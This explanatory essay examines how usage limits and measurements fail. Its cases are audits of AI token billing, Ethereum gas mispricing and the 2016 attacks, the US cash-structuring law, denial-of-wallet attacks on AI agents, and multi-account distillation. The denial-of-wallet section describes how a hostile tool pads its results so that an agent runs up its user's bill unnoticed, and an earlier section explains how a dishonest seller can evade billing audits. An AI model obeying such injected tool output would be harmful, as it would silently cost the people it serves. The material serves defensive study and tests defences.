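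Suppose λ is 0.01 and the seller adds five text tokens to every answer. The score grows by 5% each time and passes 20 after 62 answers. If the seller adds 20 tokens to every answer instead, the score passes 20 after 17 answers. Smaller overcharges take longer to detect, but they also do less damage.

The researchers tested the audit on several models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, using several ways of misreporting described in earlier work. The audit flagged dishonest reporting after fewer than about 70 answers, while keeping the chance of a false accusation below 5%. The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, it will eventually catch any seller who overstates the count on average.

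Getting the probabilities is the hard part. The auditor can compute them for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but the owner of a proprietary model would have to provide them, probably because a law required it. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite a provision of the EU's AI Act that lets authorities see the source code of high-risk AI systems when other checks have proved insufficient. That provision is a precedent for access, though its purpose is very different from checking invoices.

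### Tests of three audits

Hoque and colleagues played the role of a dishonest seller and tested how far they could inflate counts without failing an audit. They tested this statistical audit and two others, CoIn and PALACE, both designed for hidden reasoning.

| Audit | What the customer can read | What the audit checks | Highest undetected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | The answer | Whether the reasoning that the seller submits fits the answer | 1,469% |
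| PALACE | The answer | Whether the count is close to a prediction based on the prompt and answer | 247% |
| Artola Velasco and colleagues | The answer and all the reasoning | Whether the reported counts agree, over many answers, with the model's probabilities | 50.85% |

These are tests of the audits, run by researchers on public datasets. They are not evidence that any company has inflated a bill.

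Under CoIn, the seller commits to its hidden reasoning in a form that it can't alter later. The auditor then samples blocks of that reasoning and scores how well each block matches the tokens it contains and how closely it relates to the answer. The scores show that the submitted text is relevant, but not that the model wrote it while answering the question. Hoque and colleagues tried eight kinds of false submission, and all of them passed, with average inflation between 537% and 1,469%. At 1,469%, a customer who owes $100 is billed $1,569.

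The percentage is so large partly because the honest reasoning was short, mostly between about 500 and 1,800 text tokens, which left room for more relative inflation. The result is still a concern because the inflated bill could seem plausible. An honest count of 1,000 would become about 15,700, and a reasoning model may well use that many tokens on a hard problem.

PALACE uses a model trained on data from the seller to predict how much reasoning an answer should have taken. Corrupted training data could raise that prediction by 247%, and with it the count that the seller could report without standing out. Training on data from another source would remove this weakness, but the seller would still write the answers, and changes in their wording alone raised the prediction by about 30% on average. Similarly, the reviewers of JPMorgan's investment office judged its risk using a model and prices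 that the office had supplied.

The result for the third audit seems to contradict the guarantee that it will catch any seller who overcharges on average. Hoque and colleagues inflated the total by 50.85% over 1,000 answers, and the score never reached 20. Their seller varied its reports from one answer to the next. The score multiplies the evidence from each answer, so it doesn't measure the total overcharge, and a seller who knows how the test works can keep the score low while the total climbs. A smaller λ would help, because when λE is close to zero, multiplying by 1 + λE has almost the same effect as adding up the errors, and the score would follow the total more closely. But the audit would need many more answers to catch anyone.

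Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average, but Hoque and colleagues found that it was consistently too high on several reasoning datasets, which made honest sellers appear to undercharge. The proof assumes that the audited model wrote the text and that the auditor knows the model's exact probabilities. The datasets may not have met those assumptions. If so, the bias matters less in a real audit, where the model generates new answers.

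The original design also leaves less room for false reports than the later tests, which compare only the number of tokens. It has the seller show the auditor the text tokens themselves, which must spell out the visible answer, and a short answer cannot be spelled out in thousands of extra tokens.

### Taking the count away from the seller

Auditors can make cheating harder even when the seller still supplies the evidence. With CoIn, the auditor can wait for the seller to submit its reasoning before choosing the program that scores it. In tests, this cut the share of fabricated blocks that passed from 73% to at most 28%. Another check caught 95% of blocks that the seller had reused with a tiny alteration, but only 56% when the alterations were slightly larger. This check also flagged 7.4% of honest cases, too many for an auditor to treat a flag as proof of fraud.

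The more thorough remedies get the count from a source the seller can't adjust. A third-party auditor could run the same prompts on the same model. This is practical for open-weight models, but a model's output is partly random, so a second run may produce reasoning of a different length. The auditor therefore has to compare averages, or see the original reasoning and check that the model could have produced it. Bank supervisors similarly give several banks the same imaginary portfolio and compare their risk figures, which identifies models whose figures differ from the rest but doesn't establish which figures are correct.

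A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner can't tamper with and that can sign a record of what it has done. A small program inside it could count the text tokens in each answer as the model produces them and issue a signed receipt. Hoque and colleagues conclude that this would settle the dispute over visible text. The dispute over hidden reasoning would remain, because the seller could give the counting program text that the model had never generated. To prevent that, the model itself has to run in the protected area. Customers would then be trusting the hardware maker, which has no stake in the bill, instead of the seller.

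A cryptographic proof would remove even that dependence. The seller would publish a proof that a particular model carried out a particular computation, and anyone could verify it without seeing the reasoning. In theory, this is the most attractive option for secret models. Hoque and colleagues discuss it but do not build it, and they list the extra computing that both proofs and attested hardware would need at scale as an unsolved problem. Customers would not benefit from a proof that cost them more than the overcharge it prevented.

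Even when the count of text tokens is accurate, a seller can charge more by letting a model reason for longer than the task requires. An audit of the count will not detect this, since the text tokens are real. Hoque and colleagues deliberately leave this problem out of their study. Customers can protect themselves by comparing what different sellers charge to complete the same job, or by agreeing on a price per job. Neither requires them to trust a count, although a fixed price gives the seller a reason to do too little work.

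Even if a trustworthy instrument produces the record, an interested party may be able to change it afterward. An AI agent should not be able to edit its own usage log, just as a trader should not be able to edit the risk report.

Where independent measurement is too expensive, the remaining tool is a penalty. A seller that could collect an extra $10 million with a one-in-five chance of exposure would be deterred only if it expected a penalty of more than $50 million. Penalties suit text-token billing fairly well because the count on an invoice is a statement by the seller, which is an identifiable company. By contrast, Avraham Eisenberg, the trader who drained Mango Markets, never stated what his collateral was worth. The main weakness is that a seller who has studied the audits may be unlikely to get caught, as tests of all three suggest.

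Another difficulty is that the losses from a false risk figure can fall on people who did not produce it. JPMorgan lost over $6 billion on the trades and paid more than $1 billion in fines, at the expense of shareholders who had not chosen the model or valued the contracts. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors, describes penalties that fell closer to the people responsible. The bank replaced the managers in charge of the investment office and took back as much pay as it could from those most immediately involved. Its board called the losses "a serious mistake" and halved Dimon's pay for the year, from $23 million to $11.5 million.

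Personal penalties like these fall on the people who make the decisions, but they work best against deliberate misreporting. They can't deter somebody who has typed the wrong formula into a spreadsheet without realizing it. The bank also promised its board more systematic reports on which models it had approved and how it had responded to breached limits, which are more likely to catch that kind of error.

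## Ethereum gas: limiting computation with a fixed price list

Users of the Ethereum blockchain don't have to trust anyone else's record of how much computing a program did. Every node, a computer that keeps and rechecks a full copy of the blockchain, counts the computing itself, and all nodes get the same number. A safety limit based on that number still failed in 2016 because the unit undercounted some kinds of work.

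### How gas works

Anyone can put a program on Ethereum, and every node has to run it whenever somebody sends it a transaction. A program that never stopped or that filled the disk would harm every node. The nodes can't time each program and stop the slow ones, because a fast server and an old desktop would get different times. They would then disagree about which transactions had gone over the limit, and therefore about who owned what.

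Ethereum's designers instead gave each basic operation a fixed price in a unit called gas. In *Broken Metre*, Perez and Livshits (2020) calculate the price of a program that multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the answer. Loading each of the three numbers it needs costs 3 gas, the multiplication costs 5, and writing to a new place in permanent storage costs 20,000. Every transaction also costs a flat 21,000, so the total is 41,014 gas.

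The sender of a transaction sets the most gas it may use and pays for the gas in ether. If the program runs out, the nodes undo everything it did but keep the fee, as *An Empirical Study of Gas Optimization Practices in Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) explains. A second limit, the block gas limit, caps the total gas used by all transactions in a block. It is meant to bound the time and storage that every node must spend, using gas as a proxy for both. According to *Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism* (Yang, Murray and colleagues, 2019), the Ethereum Foundation timed the operations on one machine and aimed for about one microsecond of work per unit of gas.

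If an operation takes time t and costs g gas, filling a block that has a gas limit of G with that operation takes

time = G × t / g.

An adversary will choose the operation with the highest t/g, so one badly underpriced operation can defeat the limit even if all the other prices are accurate. Such an operation is an undercounted route, like a way of gaining dangerous capabilities that a training-compute threshold doesn't count.

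### The attacks of 2016

In September 2016, someone began flooding Ethereum with transactions that looked up the size of other programs' code. Each lookup cost only 20 gas but required a node to read from its disk. Wilcke (2016), in *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack*, warned miners that the transactions were making about 50,000 of these lookups per block. (A denial-of-service, or DoS, attack makes a system too busy to serve its users.) The same day, Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, reported in *Transaction spam attack* (2016) that some blocks took 20 to 60 seconds to check and that the network was producing blocks two to three times more slowly than usual.

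Every node counted the gas correctly. At 20 gas each, 50,000 lookups used 1 million gas, less than a quarter of the block limit of about 4.5 million at the time. Based on Perez and Livshits' figures, the sender paid well under a dollar for them.

A block with 1 million gas worth of these lookups would take much longer to process than one with 1 million gas worth of additions. If 50,000 lookups take 20 seconds, each takes about 400 microseconds. An addition costs 3 gas, and Perez and Livshits later measured it at about 0.08 microseconds.

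| | Additions at 3 gas | Lookups at 20 gas | Lookups at 700 gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in 1 million gas | 333,333 | 50,000 | 1,428 |
| Time per operation | 0.08 microseconds | 400 microseconds | 400 microseconds |
| Time for the block | 0.03 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

The timings come from different machines, so the table is only a rough guide, but the first two blocks differ in running time by a factor of about 700. The last column uses the price that Ethereum adopted after the attack. At that price, lookups are far less harmful but still take about twenty times as long as additions for the same gas.

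Another attack soon afterwards used an operation that deletes a program and sends its remaining money to another account. The operation cost nothing, and if the receiving account didn't exist, the nodes created and stored it. *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that the attack created about 19 million accounts. These accounts stayed on every node's disk, whereas a slow block delays nodes only while they process it.

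Developers first asked miners to reduce the block gas limit to 1.5 million. In October, they recommended 500,000 (Swende, 2016, *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*). That left room for only 23 simple payments in a block, so the protection caused long delays for ordinary users.

Buterin also described a change to the miners' software that would temporarily halve the gas limit a miner voted for whenever a block took more than five seconds to process. This change responds to processing time, which is the actual concern. Miners' clocks don't need to agree, because each miner uses its own clock only to decide its own vote.

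The lasting repair was a new price list called EIP-150, after the Ethereum Improvement Proposal (EIP), a public document setting out a change, that described it. It took effect on 18 October 2016 through a hard fork, an upgrade that every node has to install to stay on the same blockchain. The Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Gas*, part of the network's specification, lists most of the new prices, and Chen, Li and colleagues give the remaining one.

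| Operation | Gas before | Gas after |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the size of a program's code | 20 | 700 |
| Look up an account's balance | 20 | 400 |
| Read a stored value | 50 | 200 |
| Call another program | 40 | 700 |
| Delete a program | 0 | 5,000, plus 25,000 if this creates an account |

At the new price, 50,000 lookups would cost 35 million gas, nearly eight times what a block could hold before the attack. A second hard fork in November made it possible to clear out the empty accounts. It also limited each program's code to 24,576 bytes, which capped the work a caller could buy at a flat price. *Hard Fork No. 4* (Jameson, 2016) explains that nodes were charging the same price to read a long program as a short one.

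### Measuring the price list

Yang and colleagues tested the new prices by replaying more than two million blocks on a powerful server and an ordinary desktop. Most operations took less than the intended microsecond per unit of gas, but those that read from disk were much less predictable. Looking up a balance took an average of 0.87 microseconds per unit of gas on the server and 12.9 on the desktop, so the price was about right for the server but thirteen times too low for the desktop.

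The time an operation takes also depends on what the node has recently read. Nodes keep some data in fast memory, where a lookup took about a hundredth as long as one from disk. On the desktop, the median time to read a stored value was 0.03 microseconds per unit of gas, but the average was 16.8 because a minority of reads were extremely slow. A price based on the typical read would be far too low, since an adversary can ask for data that nobody has read lately.

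Balance lookups also became slower as the blockchain accumulated data, so even a price that was correct at first would have become too low. In 2019 Ethereum raised the price of reading a stored value from 200 to 800 gas, and of looking up a balance from 400 to 700. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-1884* gives the growth of the stored data as the reason.

Perez and Livshits found that, for whole transactions, EIP-150 had made gas a better measure of newly used storage but not of running time. The correlation between gas and newly used storage rose from 0.78 to 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between gas and running time was 0.53 before the change and 0.51 after it.

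They then searched automatically for programs that were as slow as possible for the gas they used. On their test machine, an average transaction used about 20 million gas per second, while the slowest programs used about 107,000. A block of these programs, using 9.9 million gas, took 93 seconds to run. An ordinary block with the same gas would have taken about half a second, and Ethereum was adding a new block roughly every 13 seconds. The slow programs relied mainly on operations whose prices Ethereum had already raised.

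By one estimate, an attack that stopped ordinary computers from keeping up with the network would have cost less than a dollar per block, and the adversary could have profited by betting that the price of ether would fall.

Perez and Livshits reported the problem privately in October 2019, before publishing it, and received a $5,000 reward. The developers of geth, the most widely used node software, were already working on faster ways to look up accounts. Their improved version cut the time to run 10 million gas worth of the slow programs from 76 seconds to 3.3 seconds. This change sped up the work without altering the price list or breaking existing programs, but it made nodes store more data.

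### A higher block limit

When Perez and Livshits wrote, the block limit was 10 million gas. By October 2025 it was 45 million, according to Squiffs in *Ethereum Foundation Announces Gas Limit Cap for Upcoming Fusaka Upgrade*. Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, is designed to allow 200 million, but validators set the limit themselves, according to The Defiant.

Raising G twentyfold makes the worst block twenty times slower unless t/g falls. With the prices and improved software of 2019, the worst block would take 67 seconds instead of 3.3. The prices and software have changed since then, so these figures don't describe today's network, but they show why developers want to correct the prices before raising the limit.

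Until December 2025, a single Ethereum transaction could use a whole block's gas. The Fusaka upgrade, which the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 7* (2025) scheduled for 3 December, capped each transaction at 16,777,216 gas. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter argue in *EIP-7825* (2024) that this makes the time needed to check a block more predictable. But a block of 200 million gas has room for eleven transactions of the maximum size, so the cap does little to limit the time needed to check the whole block if they all use underpriced operations.

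*Capping Transaction Gas* examined 252 million transactions over six months and found that the cap would affect only a small number of sophisticated users, at an extra cost of less than 0.27 ether each. In the discussion thread for *EIP-7825*, which proposed the cap, a developer objected that it would break existing applications. A low average cost doesn't fully answer that objection, because a program that needs 20 million gas in a single transaction can no longer run at any price, and its owner may be unable to rewrite it.

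Glamsterdam's new prices come from more systematic measurement than the original ones did. *Compute operations to reprice in EIP-7904* (Silva, 2026) describes running each benchmark several times to separate real differences from random variation. Some prices may go down. *EVM resources and gas costs* (Silva, 2025) found that basic computing operations could be cheaper, while some built-in functions needed to cost more.

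EIP-8038 greatly increases the gas charges for operations that use stored data. The charge for changing a stored value, for example, rises from 2,800 to 10,000 gas. Ten years after the 2016 attack, developers are also still correcting the charge for the code-size lookup that the attacker used. Under an earlier draft, this lookup should cost more than other ways of reading an account because it needs two database reads.

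Sometimes no single price can be right, because the work an operation takes depends on the system. *EIP-7667* (Buterin, 2024) proposes raising the price of hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint. Their prices reflect the time they take on an ordinary processor. Some systems now also produce a compact mathematical proof that a block is correct, and relative to other operations, hash functions take far more computation to prove than to run.

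### What the repairs cost existing programs

Correcting prices by hand is the simplest approach, but it can break programs that nobody can edit. When one program sends ether to another, it also passes on 2,300 gas so that the recipient can record the payment. Before the 2019 change, a recipient that read three stored values while doing so needed 600 gas for the reads. After the change it needed 2,400, so the payment would fail. The developers of Rootstock, a blockchain that runs the same kind of programs, warned that their own price changes could cause similar failures, though they expected these to be rare.

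The 2,300 gas allowance is also a safety limit. It is too little for the recipient to change stored data, which helps prevent a type of theft in which the recipient interrupts the sender's program halfway through. Because this limit is written in the same proxy unit, every new price list can change what it permits.

The Glamsterdam upgrade ran into this difficulty in 2026. After it went live on one test network on 6 October, the security firm ChainSecurity found projects that the upgrade would make vulnerable, according to van der Wijden (2026) in *EIP-8037/EIP-8038 Glamsterdam*. Brooks (2026) reports in *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Puts 15,000 Contracts at Risk* that the changes could affect up to 15,000 programs. Developers postponed the next test. Thompson (2026) reports in *Ethereum Split Over Glamsterdam Gas Compatibility Fixes* that they disagreed over two ways to protect older programs.

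On 26 November they decided to go ahead without changing the upgrade. Chowdhary (2026) says in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* that the next test will begin on 15 December with a block limit of 200 million gas. The upgrade doesn't have a date yet on Ethereum's main network.

Chen, Li and colleagues proposed adaptive pricing in 2017 because they expected any fixed list to contain exploitable mistakes. Under their scheme, the price of an operation rises steeply when a program uses it much more often than past programs did. Developers therefore don't have to identify underpriced operations in advance. In tests on a private blockchain, the scheme stopped known and new attacks and added almost nothing to ordinary users' costs.

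Perez and Livshits doubt that the scheme would work as well against an adversary who designed an attack around it. The scheme reacts to how often a program uses an operation, which is another proxy for execution time. It could also penalise unusual but honest programs, and developers could not know whether a fixed amount of gas passed on by a program would be enough. A more modest approach is to regularly measure the resources that operations use and revise the price list. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) recommends treating gas prices as empirical parameters in this way, instead of as constants. Prices stay predictable between revisions, but each revision can still break older programs.

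Gas adds unlike resources together, a different weakness that separate limits address. Suppose a node can safely handle 60 units of computing and 60 units of new storage in each block. A single limit of 60 on the total is safe but leaves half of that capacity unused. A single limit of 120 lets a block use all of it, but also lets somebody fill the block with 120 units of storage, twice what the node can safely handle. A separate limit of 60 on each resource lets a block use the full capacity without overloading the node.

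*EVM Workloads in the Wild* (Heimbach and Babel, 2026) provides evidence for this approach from 3,000 blocks a day on each of two blockchains throughout 2025. Writing to storage took 34.9% of the gas that programs used on Ethereum. On Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, the largest uses were reading from storage (29.2%) and computing (24.3%). Computing's share of gas on Ethereum grew as the block limit doubled that year, so a combined limit that suited the network in January might not have suited it in December.

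EIP-8037, one of the two Glamsterdam proposals behind the delay, applies the idea by metering the creation of new stored data separately, and also raises its price. The change is hard to introduce safely, partly because developers wrote older programs on the assumption that one number covers everything the programs do. Separate metering also can't correct the relative prices of operations that still share a meter, so developers will have to keep revising those by hand.

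## Caps on a single call, transaction or account

Ethereum caps the gas in each transaction and in the whole block, so a user who splits a large job into several transactions does little harm. Many other limits apply only to a single payment, language model call or customer account, with no cap on the total, even though the harm builds up across many of them.

A cap of c on each item allows a total of n × c over n items, so it limits the total only if something else limits n. An adversary can get around the cap by splitting a large amount into many small items, even if each one is measured correctly. A designer can respond by adding up related items or by punishing people who split amounts up, and US law on cash does both.

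### Cash reports and the law against structuring

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were making more use of banks. It requires banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. The report gives investigators and the tax authority a record of the transaction but doesn't stop it. Someone who wants to avoid the record can make several smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring.

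Banks must add up some of these deposits. *Aggregation*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. All of its branches count as one bank. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that handles the reports, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 in an employer's account. A bank that knows of both deposits must report $11,000.

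The total covers only one bank and one day, so Congress also made structuring a crime in 1986. The US Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* now allows up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The offence depends on the person's purpose, so it has no dollar threshold of its own to stay under.

The Supreme Court considered the law in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. A week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino said it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, but not a cashier's check, which a bank issues and guarantees. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him around the local banks.

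Ratzlaf bought checks for $9,500 each at different banks and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. At some banks he and his wife asked for two checks, one for each of them. When the staff said this would require a report, the couple cancelled the purchase. A bank could therefore add up the transactions made there, but it could not include the checks he had bought elsewhere.

Ratzlaf admitted he had split the purchases to avoid the reports. He argued that this was not enough to convict him, because the penalty clause applied only to people who broke the law "willfully" and he had not known that splitting was illegal. The Court agreed by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring "is not inevitably nefarious". Her examples included a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and people who fear that a report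 would attract burglars. She also cited an 1873 case in which the Court accepted that a person could write two $10 checks to avoid a two-cent duty on checks of $20 or more.

The shopkeeper is a weak example of innocence because she is hiding information from one of the agencies the reports are meant to inform. The person who fears burglars is a better one. In dissent, Justice Blackmun replied that anyone convicted of structuring already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions and has deliberately kept information from it. Nearly all the federal appeals courts that had considered the question had taken the same view.

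Many pending cases collapsed after the ruling because investigators had generally not collected evidence of what suspects knew about the structuring law, according to the US Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. Courts also applied the ruling to old cases, and people already convicted began to challenge their convictions. On 23 September 1994, eight months after the decision, Congress gave structuring its own penalty clause, which leaves out the word "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove only that the person meant to avoid the report. Williams, in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*, argues that the Court's stricter test may still apply to other financial crimes.

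The $10,000 limit still applies to single transactions, and a bank still can't see what its customers do elsewhere, but people who split transactions now risk prison. Congress raised C, the cost of the distortion in the earlier inequality, by adding an expected penalty. This repair works because banks know who their customers are and the police can find them.

### What the structuring law costs

The law also applies to people who have no crime to hide. In 2017, TIGTA, the inspector general for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), audited structuring investigations. The money was legal in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations where TIGTA could determine its source. ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that 231 of the investigations involved legal money and no identified tax violation, and that the government had seized $17.3 million in those cases.

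The 1994 amendment did not create this problem, because the IRS mostly used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting its owner, and the forfeiture rules had never required proof of willfulness. The audit covers only cases that the IRS chose to pursue, so it doesn't show that most people who structure deposits are honest. A business that banks just under $10,000 every week may be easier to find than a drug trafficker who uses twenty couriers. That would be a reason to worry about the enforcement, which was supposed to catch the trafficker.

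Inflation has also lowered the threshold in real terms. The $10,000 figure dates from the 1970s, and US prices have risen roughly eightfold since then, so banks now have to report many transactions that would once have been far below it. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed the director of FinCEN to raise the threshold (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September that the department might raise it and might also consider how long a bank has known the customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

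A higher threshold would spare honest businesses but would also let a launderer move the same sum in fewer pieces. A lighter requirement at a lower threshold can ease that trade-off. A law passed in November 1988, a few weeks after Ratzlaf went from bank to bank, requires banks to verify the identity of anyone who buys cashier's checks with $3,000 or more in cash. Banks don't have to report these purchases unless the Treasury asks, but investigators who later become suspicious can link them to the buyer.

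### Why an AI agent pays for the same text many times

AI agents split their activity into many parts even when nobody is trying to avoid a limit. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a document search. After each step, the program that runs the agent, called the host, sends the model everything it needs to continue. That normally includes the results of all earlier tool calls, because the model doesn't retain them. Some model providers store the conversation themselves, but the model still has to process the old results again, and the customer pays for that processing.

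Suppose the first call contains P text tokens of instructions and every tool result adds T more. The second call then contains P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth P + (N − 1)T. The model reads the first result in N − 1 later calls, the second in N − 2, and so on. Adding these up gives the formula in *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026):

total input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T.

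With P = 1,000, T = 2,000 and N = 20, the instructions account for 20,000 text tokens and the tool results for 380,000 (190 × 2,000). The session totals 400,000 tokens, although the largest call contains only 39,000.

| Calls in the session | Text tokens in the largest call | Text tokens in the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,000 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 19,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 39,000 | 400,000 |
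| 40 | 79,000 | 1,600,000 |

Doubling the number of calls quadruples the total. A cap of 40,000 text tokens per call would allow the whole session of 20 calls. A cap on the number of calls would help more, but it would count the twentieth call the same as the first, even though the twentieth has 39 times as much input. Providers often charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which lowers the bill, but the total still grows in this way. The formula also omits the model's own output, which the host usually sends back as well.

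All of this happens even when the provider counts text tokens honestly.

### Denial of wallet

An adversary can exploit this growth to run up somebody else's bill, an attack known as denial of wallet. Zhang and colleagues study an adversary who controls the output of one outside tool that the user has already approved, but has no access to the user's computer, account or instructions. Approval lets the agent call the tool, but doesn't determine how much of its output the host should keep and pay for on every later call.

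A small test with a recent model, GPT-5.5, shows the mechanism most clearly. The researchers added 400 unnecessary text tokens to a tool's first result and compared the session with a normal one. The next three calls were larger by 404, 407 and 404 tokens. When they added the same amount to every result, the excess was 404, then 812, then 1,214 tokens, as the formula predicts. When the host removed the extra text before the next call, the excess disappeared. The agent completed its task in all eight sessions, so a user who looked only at the answers would have had no reason to suspect anything.

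The main experiment had 243 runs on six model families, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. In the most extreme run, the whole session used 14,293 times as much input as its first call. The researchers could calculate dollar costs for 78 sessions, 69 with an attack and nine without. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.404, and the most expensive normal session cost $0.025. The averages were $0.82 and $0.014. At those averages, a company that ran 10,000 sessions a day would pay $8,200 a day if all of them were attacked, instead of $140.

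The ratio of 136 between the two maximums probably overstates what an attack adds to a given job, because the normal sessions had a different task. In a separate test, the researchers matched the sessions and limited them to four steps, and the most effective attack raised the cost by 25% with one provider and 31% with another. The large bills came mainly from long sessions. On Llama 3.3, by contrast, all nine runs of the simplest attack ended within two steps and did comparatively little damage. Both the formula and these findings suggest that the number of steps matters more than the size of any one result.

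Other studies report very different multiples. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, made agents write up to 658 times as many text tokens as usual while still completing the user's task. Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, measured 2 to 16 times the normal usage in a working installation of the OpenClaw agent that ran up real bills. Part of the gap arises because the agent in the 658-fold case normally wrote only 87 text tokens, whereas a real installation uses a lot of text before any attack begins. Because the multiple depends on this starting point, the total bill is a better guide to the harm.

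### Limits on the whole session

Zhang and colleagues tested four limits that the host checks before it makes another call. Each has strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The table gives the main thresholds of the moderate setting and how often each limit interrupted legitimate work.

| What the host limits | Moderate setting | Legitimate sessions interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of input | 20,000 text tokens in a call, 50,000 in a session | 0 of 1,050, for a ceiling of 20,000 tested by itself |
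| Growth from one call to the next | 10,000 text tokens, or three times the size of the first call | 2 of 1,050 |
| Number of tool calls | 5 steps in a row, 15 calls in all | 60 of 60 long tasks |
| Total cost | $0.10 | 9 of 24 long tasks |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against the four limits together, and the limits stopped all of them at every setting. The growth limit usually acted first. Because recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, the researchers also constructed seven sessions designed around the thresholds, including some that grew too slowly to trigger the growth limit. The other limits stopped those, and none of the seven cost more than $0.105. That slightly exceeds the $0.10 limit because the host can only refuse calls made after the limit is crossed. In live tests, the host stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and the other two failed because the provider rejected their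 requests as too large.

These results support limiting the session as a whole, though the researchers designed the test attacks themselves. The growth limit is the most attractive of the four because it acts early and rarely interrupts legitimate work. But it can't replace a limit on the total, because an agent that adds a modest amount of text at each step can still run up a large bill.

The host can also reduce T, the amount that each result adds to later calls. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping all earlier results, deleting them, and replacing them with short summaries written by an ordinary program using fixed rules. Keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded two times out of 12 with each of two providers when those results were deleted, and 10 and 11 times out of 12 when they were summarized. The change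 also saves money in ordinary use, so a company has a reason to make it even if it never expects an attack.

Few developers of tools have built in such limits. The researchers read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Seventeen had at least one of the four kinds of safeguard, but only one limited the cost, and none had all four. These counts are limited evidence of neglect, because most of the projects are tools and the limits belong in the host. Zhang and colleagues argue this, and the maintainers of one of the protocol's software kits said the same when the researchers reported the problem. The audit also couldn't detect limits that a company sets when it installs the software. A survey of hosts would be more informative.

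### When the budget becomes the target

A firm session budget prevents a runaway bill, but it also lets an attacker end the victim's task by deliberately using up the budget to trigger the limit. The victim loses at most the budget plus the value of the unfinished work. For a company that relies on an agent to answer customers, the interruption may cost far more than the tokens.

Even without an attacker, a budget that is slightly too small wastes almost everything spent on the task. In the test of 24 long tasks, the $0.10 limit stopped nine, and each had already passed nine of its ten milestones. Another schedule started with the same $0.10 but released more, up to $0.16, when the host confirmed that the agent had made progress. Under that schedule 22 tasks succeeded, compared with 13 under the fixed budget. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit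 of checking progress, because the second schedule also allowed more money. A flat limit of $0.16 might have done just as well.

Checking progress is still a sensible defence if the evidence comes from the host. An attacker who controls a tool can make it report that the job is nearly done, and the model may treat that report as true. The researchers therefore ignored progress reports from both the tool and the model. Some tasks have natural milestones, such as the number of invoices processed, but for open-ended research the host may have no reliable way to tell progress from activity.

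The scope of the budget determines how much an attacker can interrupt. A bad tool can end one task if each session has its own budget, but it might stop every agent until somebody raises the limit if the whole company shares a single monthly budget. Dong and Lu similarly note that an attack can exhaust a victim's usage quota and disrupt their later work. However, session budgets don't limit the total if the company runs thousands of sessions. A sensible compromise is to give each session a firm limit and alert a person well before the company-wide total reaches the level that stops any agents.

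### One customer with thousands of accounts

AI companies also limit how much each account can use. Such a limit works only if different accounts belong to different customers. An organisation that opens thousands of accounts can stay within the limit on each and still obtain thousands of times the output that one account allows.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It alleged that they did so for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers and can save much of the computing that independent development would need. Companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers to distil Claude, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

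| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

This comes to an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account. A developer whose agent makes 20 calls per task would reach that number after 35 tasks, so a cap low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also stop many ordinary customers. Use varied widely between accounts. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each.

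The companies allegedly gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The reseller mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. Anthropic therefore had to look for connections between accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on the same request. A bank also has to connect separate cash deposits to add them up, but it usually has a verified name to work with.

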